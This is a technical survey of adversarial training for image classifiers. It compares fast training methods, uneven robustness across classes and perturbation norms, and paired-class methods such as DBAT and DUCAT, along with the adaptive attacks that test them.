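Pan and Yao trained more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-18, training schedule and perturbation budget of 8/255. They kept the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy against PGD, so a method whose robustness collapses late in training doesn't score zero. All rows below use weight averaging.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds |
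|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 2,647 |
| PGD | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs and penalises changes in the model's output between the starting point and the final perturbation. It takes 38% as long as PGD and comes within 0.6 points of its robustness, though its clean accuracy is 2.6 points lower. Pan and Yao write that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD, but the methods that surpass it are mostly compared with a version without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33%.

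One-step methods are also less dependable on new datasets. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs across a whole batch, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD reached 26.90%. Having to retune a fast method for each dataset may take up much of the time it saves.

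## Uneven protection across classes and kinds of perturbation

Robust accuracy is an average over all classes, measured against one kind of attack. An adversarially trained model can resist most attacks on pictures of automobiles but hardly any on pictures of cats. It can also withstand small changes to every pixel but fail when an attacker slightly distorts the shapes in a picture.

### Strong and weak classes

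*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured errors separately for each CIFAR-10 class, using PreAct ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy for the two easiest and two hardest classes.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
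| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between automobiles and cats from 9.5 points to 28.7, and under attack the gap is 48.4 points. (Elsewhere the paper reports a clean accuracy for cats one or two points higher.) CIFAR-10 has the same number of images of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference. Mistakes on clean images explain only part of the cats' low robustness. Of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, 70% of the automobiles but only 27% of the cats are still classified correctly under PGD.

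The clean error rate roughly triples for both cats (from 11.3% to 34.8%) and automobiles (from 1.8% to 6.1%), so the wider gap between them might just reflect a general loss of accuracy that multiplies every class's errors. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility, and they built a simple model to show that adversarial training can also shift errors from one class to another.

### Why the harder class loses more

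Their model has two equally common, normally distributed classes, centred at equal distances on either side of zero. One class is compact, and the other has a standard deviation $K$ times as large, which makes it harder to classify. With a linear classifier, the problem reduces to choosing a threshold on a line.

For example, suppose the compact class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The attacker can move an input by 1, which is equivalent to moving the centres to −1 and +1. The table compares two thresholds, one that minimises average clean error and one that minimises average robust error.

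| Threshold | Compact class, clean error | Spread-out class, clean error | Compact class, robust error | Spread-out class, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (best clean) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| +0.24 (best robust) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

Switching to the robust threshold raises the average clean error by 1.6 points, but the spread-out class loses 6.8 points of clean accuracy while the compact class gains 3.5. The spread-out class even becomes less robust than it was at the clean threshold. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, clean error always rises for the spread-out class and falls for the compact class, as long as the attack is too weak to push the centres past each other.

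The threshold shifts because the attack pushes both classes towards the middle, where examples of the compact class then lie more densely. Moving the threshold away from the compact class therefore prevents more errors in that class than it adds in the spread-out one.

The attacker in this model always finds the worst perturbation, so a stronger training attack wouldn't help. The disparity arises because clean and attacked examples share one threshold and the objective counts only the average error. The model doesn't fully explain the real networks, where automobiles also lost clean accuracy. Similarity between classes may also contribute. Cats and dogs look alike, and Wei and colleagues found that overfitting networks stop using features that several classes share.

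### Narrowing the gap

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning, starts from an adversarially trained model and repeatedly measures each class's errors on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, such as 5 points, the algorithm increases that class's weight in the loss, the size of its training perturbations (up to 16/255), or both. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

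| Training | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average accuracy under PGD | Worst class, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| More weight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Larger perturbations | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The combination lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points but raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 13 points. On SVHN, it also raises average clean accuracy by 1.7 points, so a fairer model isn't necessarily less accurate. However, the robustness figures come from PGD alone.

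Xu and colleagues found that increasing weight alone has a drawback. When they put more weight on the boundary error of one class, deer, that error fell but the clean error rose. Boundary error is the share of images that an attack can push across the boundary. Larger perturbations lowered it without raising the clean error.

Another approach is to change the labels. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a ResNet-18 with label smoothing, giving the correct class a target of 80% for every image. They then changed the target to 95% for the hard classes and 65% for the easy ones. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the two hardest classes, while the average barely changed (52.12% and 52.36%). A sharper label has a stronger effect on the decision boundary, so giving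 sharper labels to the hard classes partly offsets the easy classes' advantage. Their full method takes soft labels from a teacher network and adjusts the sharpness for each class during training, according to how poorly the student performs on that class.

This result is in some tension with research on robust overfitting, which found that certain labels on hard images encouraged memorisation. Both findings can hold if the hard classes also contain many images that the network can learn robustly. Zhao and colleagues also picked the epoch with the best combination of average and worst-class robustness, which would hide damage from later overfitting.

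In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) add an output that marks an image as perturbed. During training, this output gets 3% of the target probability and the original class keeps 97%, so the boundary remains shared. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the error rate across the 1,000 classes, in percentage points.

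| Training | Clean error | Error under 40-step PGD | Spread between classes, clean | Spread between classes, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 94.06% | 15.65 | 4.71 |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 70.32% | 17.78 | 15.77 |
| Adversarial with extra output | 26.70% | 32.70% | 16.76 | 15.33 |

The method improves average accuracy much more than fairness across classes. The 5.73% reduction in class imbalance reported in the abstract is a relative change, equal to about one point of standard deviation. Under attack, the spread shrank by less than half a point. The ordinary model has a small spread under attack only because it fails on nearly every class.

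Even the gain in average robustness is doubtful. An accuracy of 67.3% would be far above the peak of 37.3% that Rice and colleagues' ImageNet model reached with about half the budget. The attack also left the ordinary model with almost 6% accuracy, though a strong attack should bring it close to zero. This may be because PGD raised the loss by increasing the probability of the extra output, without pushing the image into a wrong class. AutoAttack or an adaptive attack could test this.

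Many other remedies adjust the weight or attack strength for each class, or optimise the worst class directly. *GF-Score* (2026) points out that these methods change the training procedure and don't help people audit a model already in use. Such audits matter because an average can conceal differences of more than 30 points between classes.

### Why protection depends on the norm

At the perturbation sizes usually used for CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ∞ cube nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other. The cube's corners lie outside the ball, but the ball allows a much larger change to any single pixel value. A decision boundary can therefore cross one without crossing the other.

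For example, suppose two linear classifiers both give an image a score of 1, and the prediction changes if the score falls below 0. Classifier A uses only one pixel value, with a weight of 10. Classifier B uses all 3,072 values, each with a weight of 0.02. The table shows how far each attack can lower the score.

| Classifier | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (one large weight) | 0.31 | 5.00 |
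| B (many small weights) | 1.93 | 0.55 |

A withstands the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ2 attack, and B does the opposite. Training against one norm therefore favours features that may be easy to attack under the other.

Different budgets in the same norm are simpler to compare because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Protection at one budget therefore also covers smaller budgets, but training does not require protection against perturbations larger than the training budget.

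In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained two WRN-28-10 models on CIFAR-10, one against each norm, and tested both with twelve attacks.

| Attack on the test images | Accuracy after ℓ2 training (0.5) | Accuracy after ℓ∞ training (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.38% | 50.98% |
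| Shifted colours (ReColor) | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Artificial snow | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Changes made through JPEG compression | 64.22% | 54.02% |
| Slight spatial distortion (StAdv) | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| Worst of all twelve for each image | 0.10% | 1.31% |

The ℓ∞ model is 11 points worse than the ℓ2 model against ℓ2 attacks but 22 points better against ℓ∞ attacks. The sizes of the two sets of allowed perturbations probably explain much of this asymmetry. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 2.3/255, which is well inside the ℓ∞ cube, while an ℓ∞ attack can go far outside the ℓ2 ball.

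Both models have a shared boundary and the same architecture, so these differences come from the choice of training attack. Neither model has useful protection against spatial distortion, which moves parts of the picture by about a pixel or less. Along a sharp edge, a tiny movement can change pixel values by much more than 8/255.

### Training against several kinds at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that training on every kind of perturbation that matters cannot always fix uneven protection. They use Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones, and add an attacker with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes.

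An ℓ∞ attack of size 2η can flip all the weak features but not the reliable one. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can flip the reliable feature but has little effect on the weak ones, because there are so many of them. After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive example has a reliable feature that usually indicates "positive" and weak features that together indicate "negative". A negative example looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attack. Whatever the classifier predicts for such inputs, it is wrong about one of the two groups, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always predicting the same class.

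Because this bound holds for every classifier, a better training method can't overcome it. The limit may be less strict for real images, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on them with two strategies. The "max" strategy applies every type of attack to each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the versions. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can choose the more damaging of two attacks for each image. The first pair is an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2000/255. The second pair is the same ℓ∞ attack and one that rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels.

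| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Max | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks helps. Without a conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness, a single model could reach 66.2%, so the conflict lowers accuracy by about 5 points. The networks classified all the perturbed training images correctly, so they had enough capacity to enclose both kinds of perturbation around those images. But they were less robust on new images, as in robust overfitting.

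A model that withstands each attack separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Mixing a weaker ℓ∞ perturbation with a smaller rotation and shift reduced the "max" model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

On MNIST, a weak training attack caused a different failure. Networks trained with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This works well against ℓ∞ attacks because most pixels are black and the attacker can't raise them past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels that far, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD doesn't find these changes. The networks appeared robust during training, but gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%.

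Both strategies also need more compute with each added attack. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that people therefore often fine-tune an existing model instead, training on one attack at a time, chosen at random or with a preference for those the model handles worst. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers, like older convolutional networks, have lower robust accuracy under combined ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, though more training data still improved it.

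### Attacks discovered after training

Developers can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Dai and colleagues therefore look for training that generalises to unseen attacks and lets developers add new ones later. They prove that, apart from sampling error,

$$\text{loss under attack 1} - \text{loss under attack 2} \;\le\; M\,(D_1 + D_2)$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the averages of the largest changes each attack can cause in the logits, and $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits. The bound holds because an attack that hardly changes the logits can't move the loss far from its clean value. This suggests adding a penalty for the distance between clean and perturbed logits. But the penalty directly reduces this distance only for the known attack. The distance may stay large for an unseen attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any protection against it.

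In one experiment with ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy against spatial distortion from 2.08% to 48.23%, and accuracy against the worst of four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, and training took twice as long. In the comparison with twelve attacks, which used half the penalty weight, accuracy against spatial distortion reached only 17.44%, and worst-case accuracy was 5.94%. The spatial attack used just 20 steps, so a stronger one might reduce these gains.

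Fine-tuning a model on a new attack can undo earlier protection. After ten epochs of training on spatial distortion alone, the accuracy of a model first trained against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.70% to 45.45% on those attacks. When the penalty was used in both the initial training and the fine-tuning, accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Dai and colleagues then added ℓ∞ and colour attacks one after another, while still sampling from the earlier attacks. The final model had 34.92% accuracy against the worst of the four after 27 hours of training, compared with 37.44% after 61 hours for the "max" strategy.

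### Noise, blur and fog

Natural corruptions can change an image much more than an adversarial perturbation does. If fog replaces 30% of each pixel's brightness with white, a dark value of 40 becomes about 105, a change eight times the usual perturbation budget. Adversarial training does not constrain the model's predictions on images that far from the original.

Amerehi and Healy tested their models on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, at five severity levels. The ordinary model had an average error of 58.06%, the adversarially trained model 71.41%, and the version with the extra output 66.43%. The ordinary model did better for most corruption types and severities.

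Most of this difference comes from lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training raised the error by 11.3 points on clean images and by 13.4 points on corrupted ones. Corruption added only slightly more error to the adversarially trained model than to the ordinary one, 39.2 points compared with 37.2. To the extent that the shared boundary lowers clean accuracy, it also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training gave no extra protection against the corruptions because the training attack never produces fog or blur.

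The average may hide differences between corruptions. Noise mostly alters fine detail, which a robust model should depend on less, whereas fog and low contrast change large areas of the image at once. Adversarial training should therefore help more with noise than with fog. In a separate test on ImageNet-X, which labels images by what makes them difficult, adversarially trained models had relatively fewer problems with unusual styles and textures, though their overall error was higher.

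### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, even a picture of something absent from its training data. Many systems add a detector that scores how familiar an image looks and rejects images with low scores. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a familiar image higher than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is chance.

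Detection got worse as the adversarial training budget grew. The first row shows the same training with a budget of zero. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| ℓ∞ training budget | Classification accuracy | Mean AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90% | 88.90% | 42.27% |
| 1/255 | 72.13% | 85.86% | 53.04% |
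| 4/255 | 63.94% | 80.26% | 65.47% |
| 8/255 | 54.55% | 70.62% | 73.24% |

Part of the decline comes from the classifier's mistakes. Detectors that use the highest class probability often treat a misclassified familiar image as unfamiliar. Across all the models, these detectors had an AUROC of 90.72% for correctly classified images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. At those rates, the drop in classification accuracy from 75.90% to 54.55% would lower the AUROC by only about 5 points, but the table shows a fall of 18. Krumpl and colleagues also observe that adversarial training compresses the differences between logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. Detectors that compare an image's internal features with those of the training images were less sensitive to the loss of accuracy.

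Large ℓ2 budgets reduced detection too, so the problem isn't specific to one norm. Because all the adversarially trained models keep the original labels, these results can't show whether the shared boundary is responsible.

An attacker can also target the detector by making a familiar image look unfamiliar or the reverse. According to *HALO*, earlier methods that trained only on attacked unfamiliar images remained vulnerable to attacks on familiar ones. HALO trains on both, using a version of the TRADES loss and helper examples like those in HAT. It raised AUROC over the next best method by an average of 3.15 points without an attack and 7.07 points under attack.

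## Giving perturbed examples classes of their own

The methods described so far train perturbed images on their original class or on a target that still favours it, so comparing them can't show whether this choice of target causes the loss of clean accuracy. Two recent methods instead give every class a second class for its perturbed images, then merge each pair when the model makes a prediction.

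### Two classes in place of one

Levi and Kontorovich call their method Double Boundary Adversarial Training (DBAT). If a dataset has $C$ classes, the network has $2C$ outputs, and class $y + C$ holds the perturbed images of class $y$. On CIFAR-10, for example, "cat" is class 3 and "perturbed cat" is class 13. Each training image goes through four steps:

1. Pick a random target from the $2C$ classes, leaving out the image's own class and its pair.
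2. Run ten steps of PGD that make the target class more likely.
3. Label the clean image $y$ and the perturbed image $y + C$.
4. Update the weights on both images, with equal weight.

Ordinary PGD only moves an image away from its correct class. With paired classes, it could push a cat into "perturbed cat", which doesn't count as a mistake once the pair is merged. Random targets prevent this, and Levi and Kontorovich expect them to make the perturbed images more varied.

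The model predicts the class whose pair contains the highest probability. Suppose it gives "cat" 5%, "perturbed cat" 40%, "dog" 30% and "perturbed dog" 25%. The highest is 40%, so the prediction is "cat". Adding the probabilities in each pair would instead give "dog", 55% to 45%. Such cases must be rare, because clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.01% with either rule.

Giving perturbed examples their own classes is meant to let the boundaries between clean classes stay simple, because they no longer have to bend around perturbed images. In a test with two groups of points in two dimensions, DBAT learned smoother boundaries than standard adversarial training.

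### The theoretical case for splitting

Levi and Kontorovich support the idea with an argument about VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. More flexible families need more data. If a family has VC dimension $V$ and each of $k$ classes has its own yes-or-no classifier, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the test error of every classifier exceeds its training error by at most about

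$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Now suppose that each class's region is a union of two simpler regions from a family with VC dimension $V/2$. Learning these separately doubles the number of classes, but the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{V/2 + \log(2k/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $V = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound shrinks by 29%, because halving $V$ lowers it far more than the slightly larger logarithm raises it. Some families do behave this way, such as balls in $d$ dimensions, which have VC dimension $d + 1$, while unions of two balls have at least $2d$.

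Levi and Kontorovich call this a plausibility argument and admit several limits. VC dimension is not very useful for deep networks, though they give a similar argument using Rademacher complexity, which suits networks better. The bound counts ordinary mistakes rather than mistakes under the worst perturbation. It also assumes the attacker chose the perturbations before seeing any data, whereas a real attacker adapts to the trained model.

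The bound covers each of the $2k$ classifiers separately, but predictions for the merged class "cat" can be wrong if either of its two classifiers is wrong. In the example above, the sum of their two bounds is 1.42 times the original bound, so this calculation no longer favours splitting. The sum is only an upper limit, so splitting could still help in practice.

### What DBAT gains and loses

The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. The attack takes the merging into account.

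| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.43% / 0% | 79.30% / 0% | 96.85% / 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 85.10% / 51.52% | 56.73% / 24.12% | 89.90% / 45.25% |
| DBAT | 95.01% / 40.08% | 75.18% / 18.17% | 96.86% / 40.49% |

DBAT recovers 96% of the lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 82% on CIFAR-100 and all of it on SVHN, but it loses 11.4, 6.0 and 4.8 points of robust accuracy, respectively. Levi and Kontorovich say they want to protect a classifier without sacrificing its clean accuracy and aren't trying to match the most robust models.

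If all mistakes are equally bad, DBAT is the best of the three CIFAR-10 models when attackers perturb between 1% and 46% of the images. But Generalist, which keeps the original labels and averages two learners' weights, does better than DBAT when attackers perturb more than 24% of the images. It has 91.03% clean and 52.91% robust accuracy with the same architecture.

Levi and Kontorovich also varied the weight $\lambda$ of the perturbed images in the loss.

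| Weight $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.81% | 95.70% | 95.01% | 93.52% | 92.56% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 18.40% | 34.56% | 40.08% | 42.97% | 45.91% |

Even with separate classes, putting more weight on the perturbed images raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, although the loss of clean accuracy is small over a wide range of weights. Even at $\lambda = 8$, DBAT is less robust than standard training, and above about 10 the training becomes unstable. When the weight is small, clean accuracy is higher than the ordinary model's, so the perturbed images seem to act partly as useful extra data.

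Levi and Kontorovich tested DBAT on 18 kinds of natural corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, at five levels of severity. It beat the next best adversarially trained model by an average of 8.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on CIFAR-100. Its lead in clean accuracy is 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, so better clean accuracy may explain about half of its lead on corrupted images for CIFAR-10 and all of it for CIFAR-100.

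Levi and Kontorovich also tested DBAT against attacks it had not trained on. Its largest lead over any other method was 14 points against PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 20 points with an ℓ1 budget of 12. It also did better against DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary, but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack. These attacks are weaker tests than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DBAT's accuracy is 54.61% against PGD but 40.08% against AutoAttack, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with 3 points for standard training. Levi and Kontorovich think the extra classes may have become specialised in PGD perturbations.

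### How much comes from the labels

Besides changing the labels, DBAT trains on clean images and attacks towards random classes, and a random target usually weakens the attack. Levi and Kontorovich tested random targets separately on CIFAR-10, which allows a comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training attack | Original labels | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|
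| Ordinary PGD | 85.10% / 51.52% | 92.18% / 44.13% |
| PGD towards a random class | About 88% / 45.94% | 95.01% / 40.08% |

With either attack, moving from the left column to the right raises clean accuracy by about 7 points and lowers robust accuracy by 6 or 7. Random targets account for the other 3 points of DBAT's gain in clean accuracy, and they help standard training by about the same amount.

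Even the 7 points may not come entirely from the new labels, because standard training uses only perturbed images, while DBAT uses clean ones too. Levi and Kontorovich don't report a fair control, which would train on both with the original labels. They report that weight averaging and Cutout, which hides a small square of each training image, together add 2.2 points to DBAT's clean accuracy and 3.6 to its robust accuracy.

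The new classes don't make training cheaper either. DBAT takes up to 3% longer than TRADES.

### What the attacker knows about the merging

The network outputs $2C$ probabilities, and separate code merges them. An attacker could have a copy of the network without that code, so Levi and Kontorovich measured accuracy under AutoAttack for three levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
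|---|---|---|---|
| The network's weights only | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| The weights, and a guess at the merging rule | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
| The weights and the exact rule in use | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

They consider the second attacker the most realistic and the third unrealistically strong, since a developer could publish the weights but keep the merging rule private or keep changing it. They still use the third attacker for their main results, which is the right choice because there are only a few sensible ways to merge two numbers, and the likely alternatives give almost the same predictions. Hiding the rule protects the model only until someone tries the obvious candidates. On SVHN, robust accuracy is 16 points lower against an attacker who knows the rule than against one who ignores it.

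Some of the other tests used attacks that leave out the merging rule. DBAT kept between 84.5% and 86.8% accuracy against three attacks that alter the network's probabilities, logits or internal features. These figures are a poor measure of its robustness, because AutoAttack with the merging rule reduces the model's accuracy to 40.08%.

### Softer labels

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues add paired classes for a different reason. They had found perturbed images that every standard method fails on and wanted other classes to put them in. They call these extra classes dummy classes and their method DUmmy Classes-based Adversarial Training (DUCAT).

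Wang and colleagues first tried fully separate labels, labeling clean cats "cat" and perturbed cats "dummy cat". The model had surprisingly high accuracy on clean images and against ten-step PGD, but its robustness collapsed under AutoAttack. They conclude that it had overfitted to the training attack. DBAT also uses fully separate labels and keeps 40% accuracy, so they don't always cause a collapse.

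DUCAT therefore splits the target between the two classes of a pair. The loss is

$$-\alpha\big[\beta_1 \log p_y(x) + (1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+C}(x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2 \log p_{y+C}(x') + (1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\big]$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $x'$ the perturbed one. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. A clean cat then has a target of 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", while a perturbed cat still has a target of 100% "dummy cat". Only the clean label is soft in practice. It teaches the model that the two classes are related, so if it can't manage one, the other is a better choice than "dog".

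When the dummy classes are introduced also matters. On CIFAR-10, DUCAT uses normal adversarial training with the original labels for the first 105 epochs and the dummy classes only for the last 25, so they are added to a network that is already robust. Longer training on the new labels seems to damage that robustness, since starting five epochs earlier opened a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy against PGD and accuracy against AutoAttack.

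Adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training on ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 88.81% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 58.61%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 14 points and AutoAttack accuracy stayed about the same. TRADES was the exception. Adding DUCAT to it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the TRADES attack, whose perturbed images gather near the decision boundary and don't form a natural class.

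### Is the merging step part of the model?

Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that an attacker could work around the dummy classes. Their threat model gives the attacker the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the step that merges the pairs. They argue that this step runs outside the network, so it isn't part of what researchers usually call white-box access. They add that a developer can shuffle the classes so "dummy cat" isn't at a predictable position. The attacker would then have to work out the pairs by querying the system.

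This is weak protection, because someone with the weights and the training data doesn't need to query the developer's system. They should be able to find the extra output paired with the cat class by perturbing a few cat images and seeing which extra output responds. An adaptive attack has to account for the merging, because that is how DUCAT turns a dummy prediction back into a correct answer.

They also tested whether an attacker could avoid the dummy class by aiming at another class. They picked a wrong class at random for each image and ran ten steps of targeted PGD. DUCAT kept 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% against ordinary PGD, so they conclude that targeted attacks are less dangerous. But a random target is often hard to reach. Pushing a cat towards "truck" may fail when pushing it towards "dog" would work, so a proper test tries every wrong class and counts the image as a failure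 if any attempt succeeds. Standard adversarial training scored 73.02% on the same random-target test, nearly 3 points better than DUCAT, even though DUCAT led by more than 13 points under ordinary PGD.

### Counting the right failures

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why ordinary attacks overestimate DUCAT's robustness. An ordinary attack counts as successful when the correct class no longer has the largest logit:

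$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0$$

Moving a cat into "dummy cat" meets this condition, and DUCAT has trained the network to make that the easiest move. Merging then turns the prediction back into "cat", so the attack has achieved nothing. The correct condition for a network with paired classes is

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+C\}} z_i < 0$$

which requires some class outside the pair to beat both members of it. Suppose that a perturbed cat has logits of 1 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog", with all others lower. The first expression is −3, which counts as a success. The second is +1, so the merged prediction is still right. Somewhere else in the ball, "dog" might reach 3.5 while "dummy cat" falls to 3, but an attack that is heading for "dummy cat" is unlikely to find that point.

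Yu and colleagues built an attack based on the corrected condition and ran it on Wang and colleagues' models. The table compares each model with one trained by the same method without DUCAT. For the models trained without DUCAT, it uses Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack figures.

| Dataset and base method | Base method, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, corrected attack | Gain in clean accuracy from DUCAT (points) |
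|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% | 13.8 |

(A figure in the same paper gives slightly different values for the first model, with accuracy falling from 56.80% to 26.42%.) All six DUCAT models are less robust than the methods they were meant to improve. On each dataset, the MART model gains the least clean accuracy and loses the least robustness, which is consistent with an ordinary trade-off.

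The base methods were evaluated with AutoAttack rather than an attack designed for them, which favours them slightly. But AutoAttack is a strong test for standard adversarial training, and a better attack would have to lower standard adversarial training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 17 points to match DUCAT's.

DUCAT's trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also looks poor next to methods that keep the original labels. One such method, which adapts the perturbation size to each image, reached 88.31% clean accuracy and 44.32% AutoAttack accuracy on the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is half a point lower than DUCAT's, but its AutoAttack accuracy is about 15 points higher.

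Yu and colleagues did not test DBAT. Its 40.08% comes from an attack that uses the merging rule, so it should be much less inflated than DUCAT's 58.61%. The figure is still an upper bound, and a more specialised attack might lower it.

### Why merging restores the shared boundary

The corrected condition also explains why paired classes can't remove the basic difficulty. Let $A_y$ be the region where the network predicts "cat" and $A_{y+C}$ the region where it predicts "perturbed cat". After merging, the model answers "cat" everywhere in

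$$R_y = A_y \cup A_{y+C}$$

and the line between the two parts has no effect on the answer. An attacker fails on a cat image exactly when the whole ball around it lies inside $R_y$. This is the same requirement as in standard adversarial training, with one region that has to hold both the clean cat and all its perturbed versions. The merged model is simply a classifier with $C$ classes, and each class has a shared boundary.

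The merged model is therefore subject to the same limits as every other classifier. If two images of different classes have overlapping balls, the model must be wrong somewhere in the overlap. On Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones, a merged model with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Robust error can also be divided into clean error and boundary error here. The table uses AutoAttack for the standard models and DBAT, and Yu and colleagues' attack for DUCAT.

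| CIFAR-10 model | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, WRN-34-10 | 14.9% | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| DBAT, WRN-34-10 | 5.0% | 54.9% | 59.9% |
| Standard, ResNet-18 | 17.1% | 36.2% | 53.3% |
| DUCAT, ResNet-18 | 11.2% | 59.3% | 70.5% |

Both methods lower the clean error but raise the boundary error by more than 20 points, meaning that many more correctly classified clean images lie close enough to the merged boundary for an attack to push them across.

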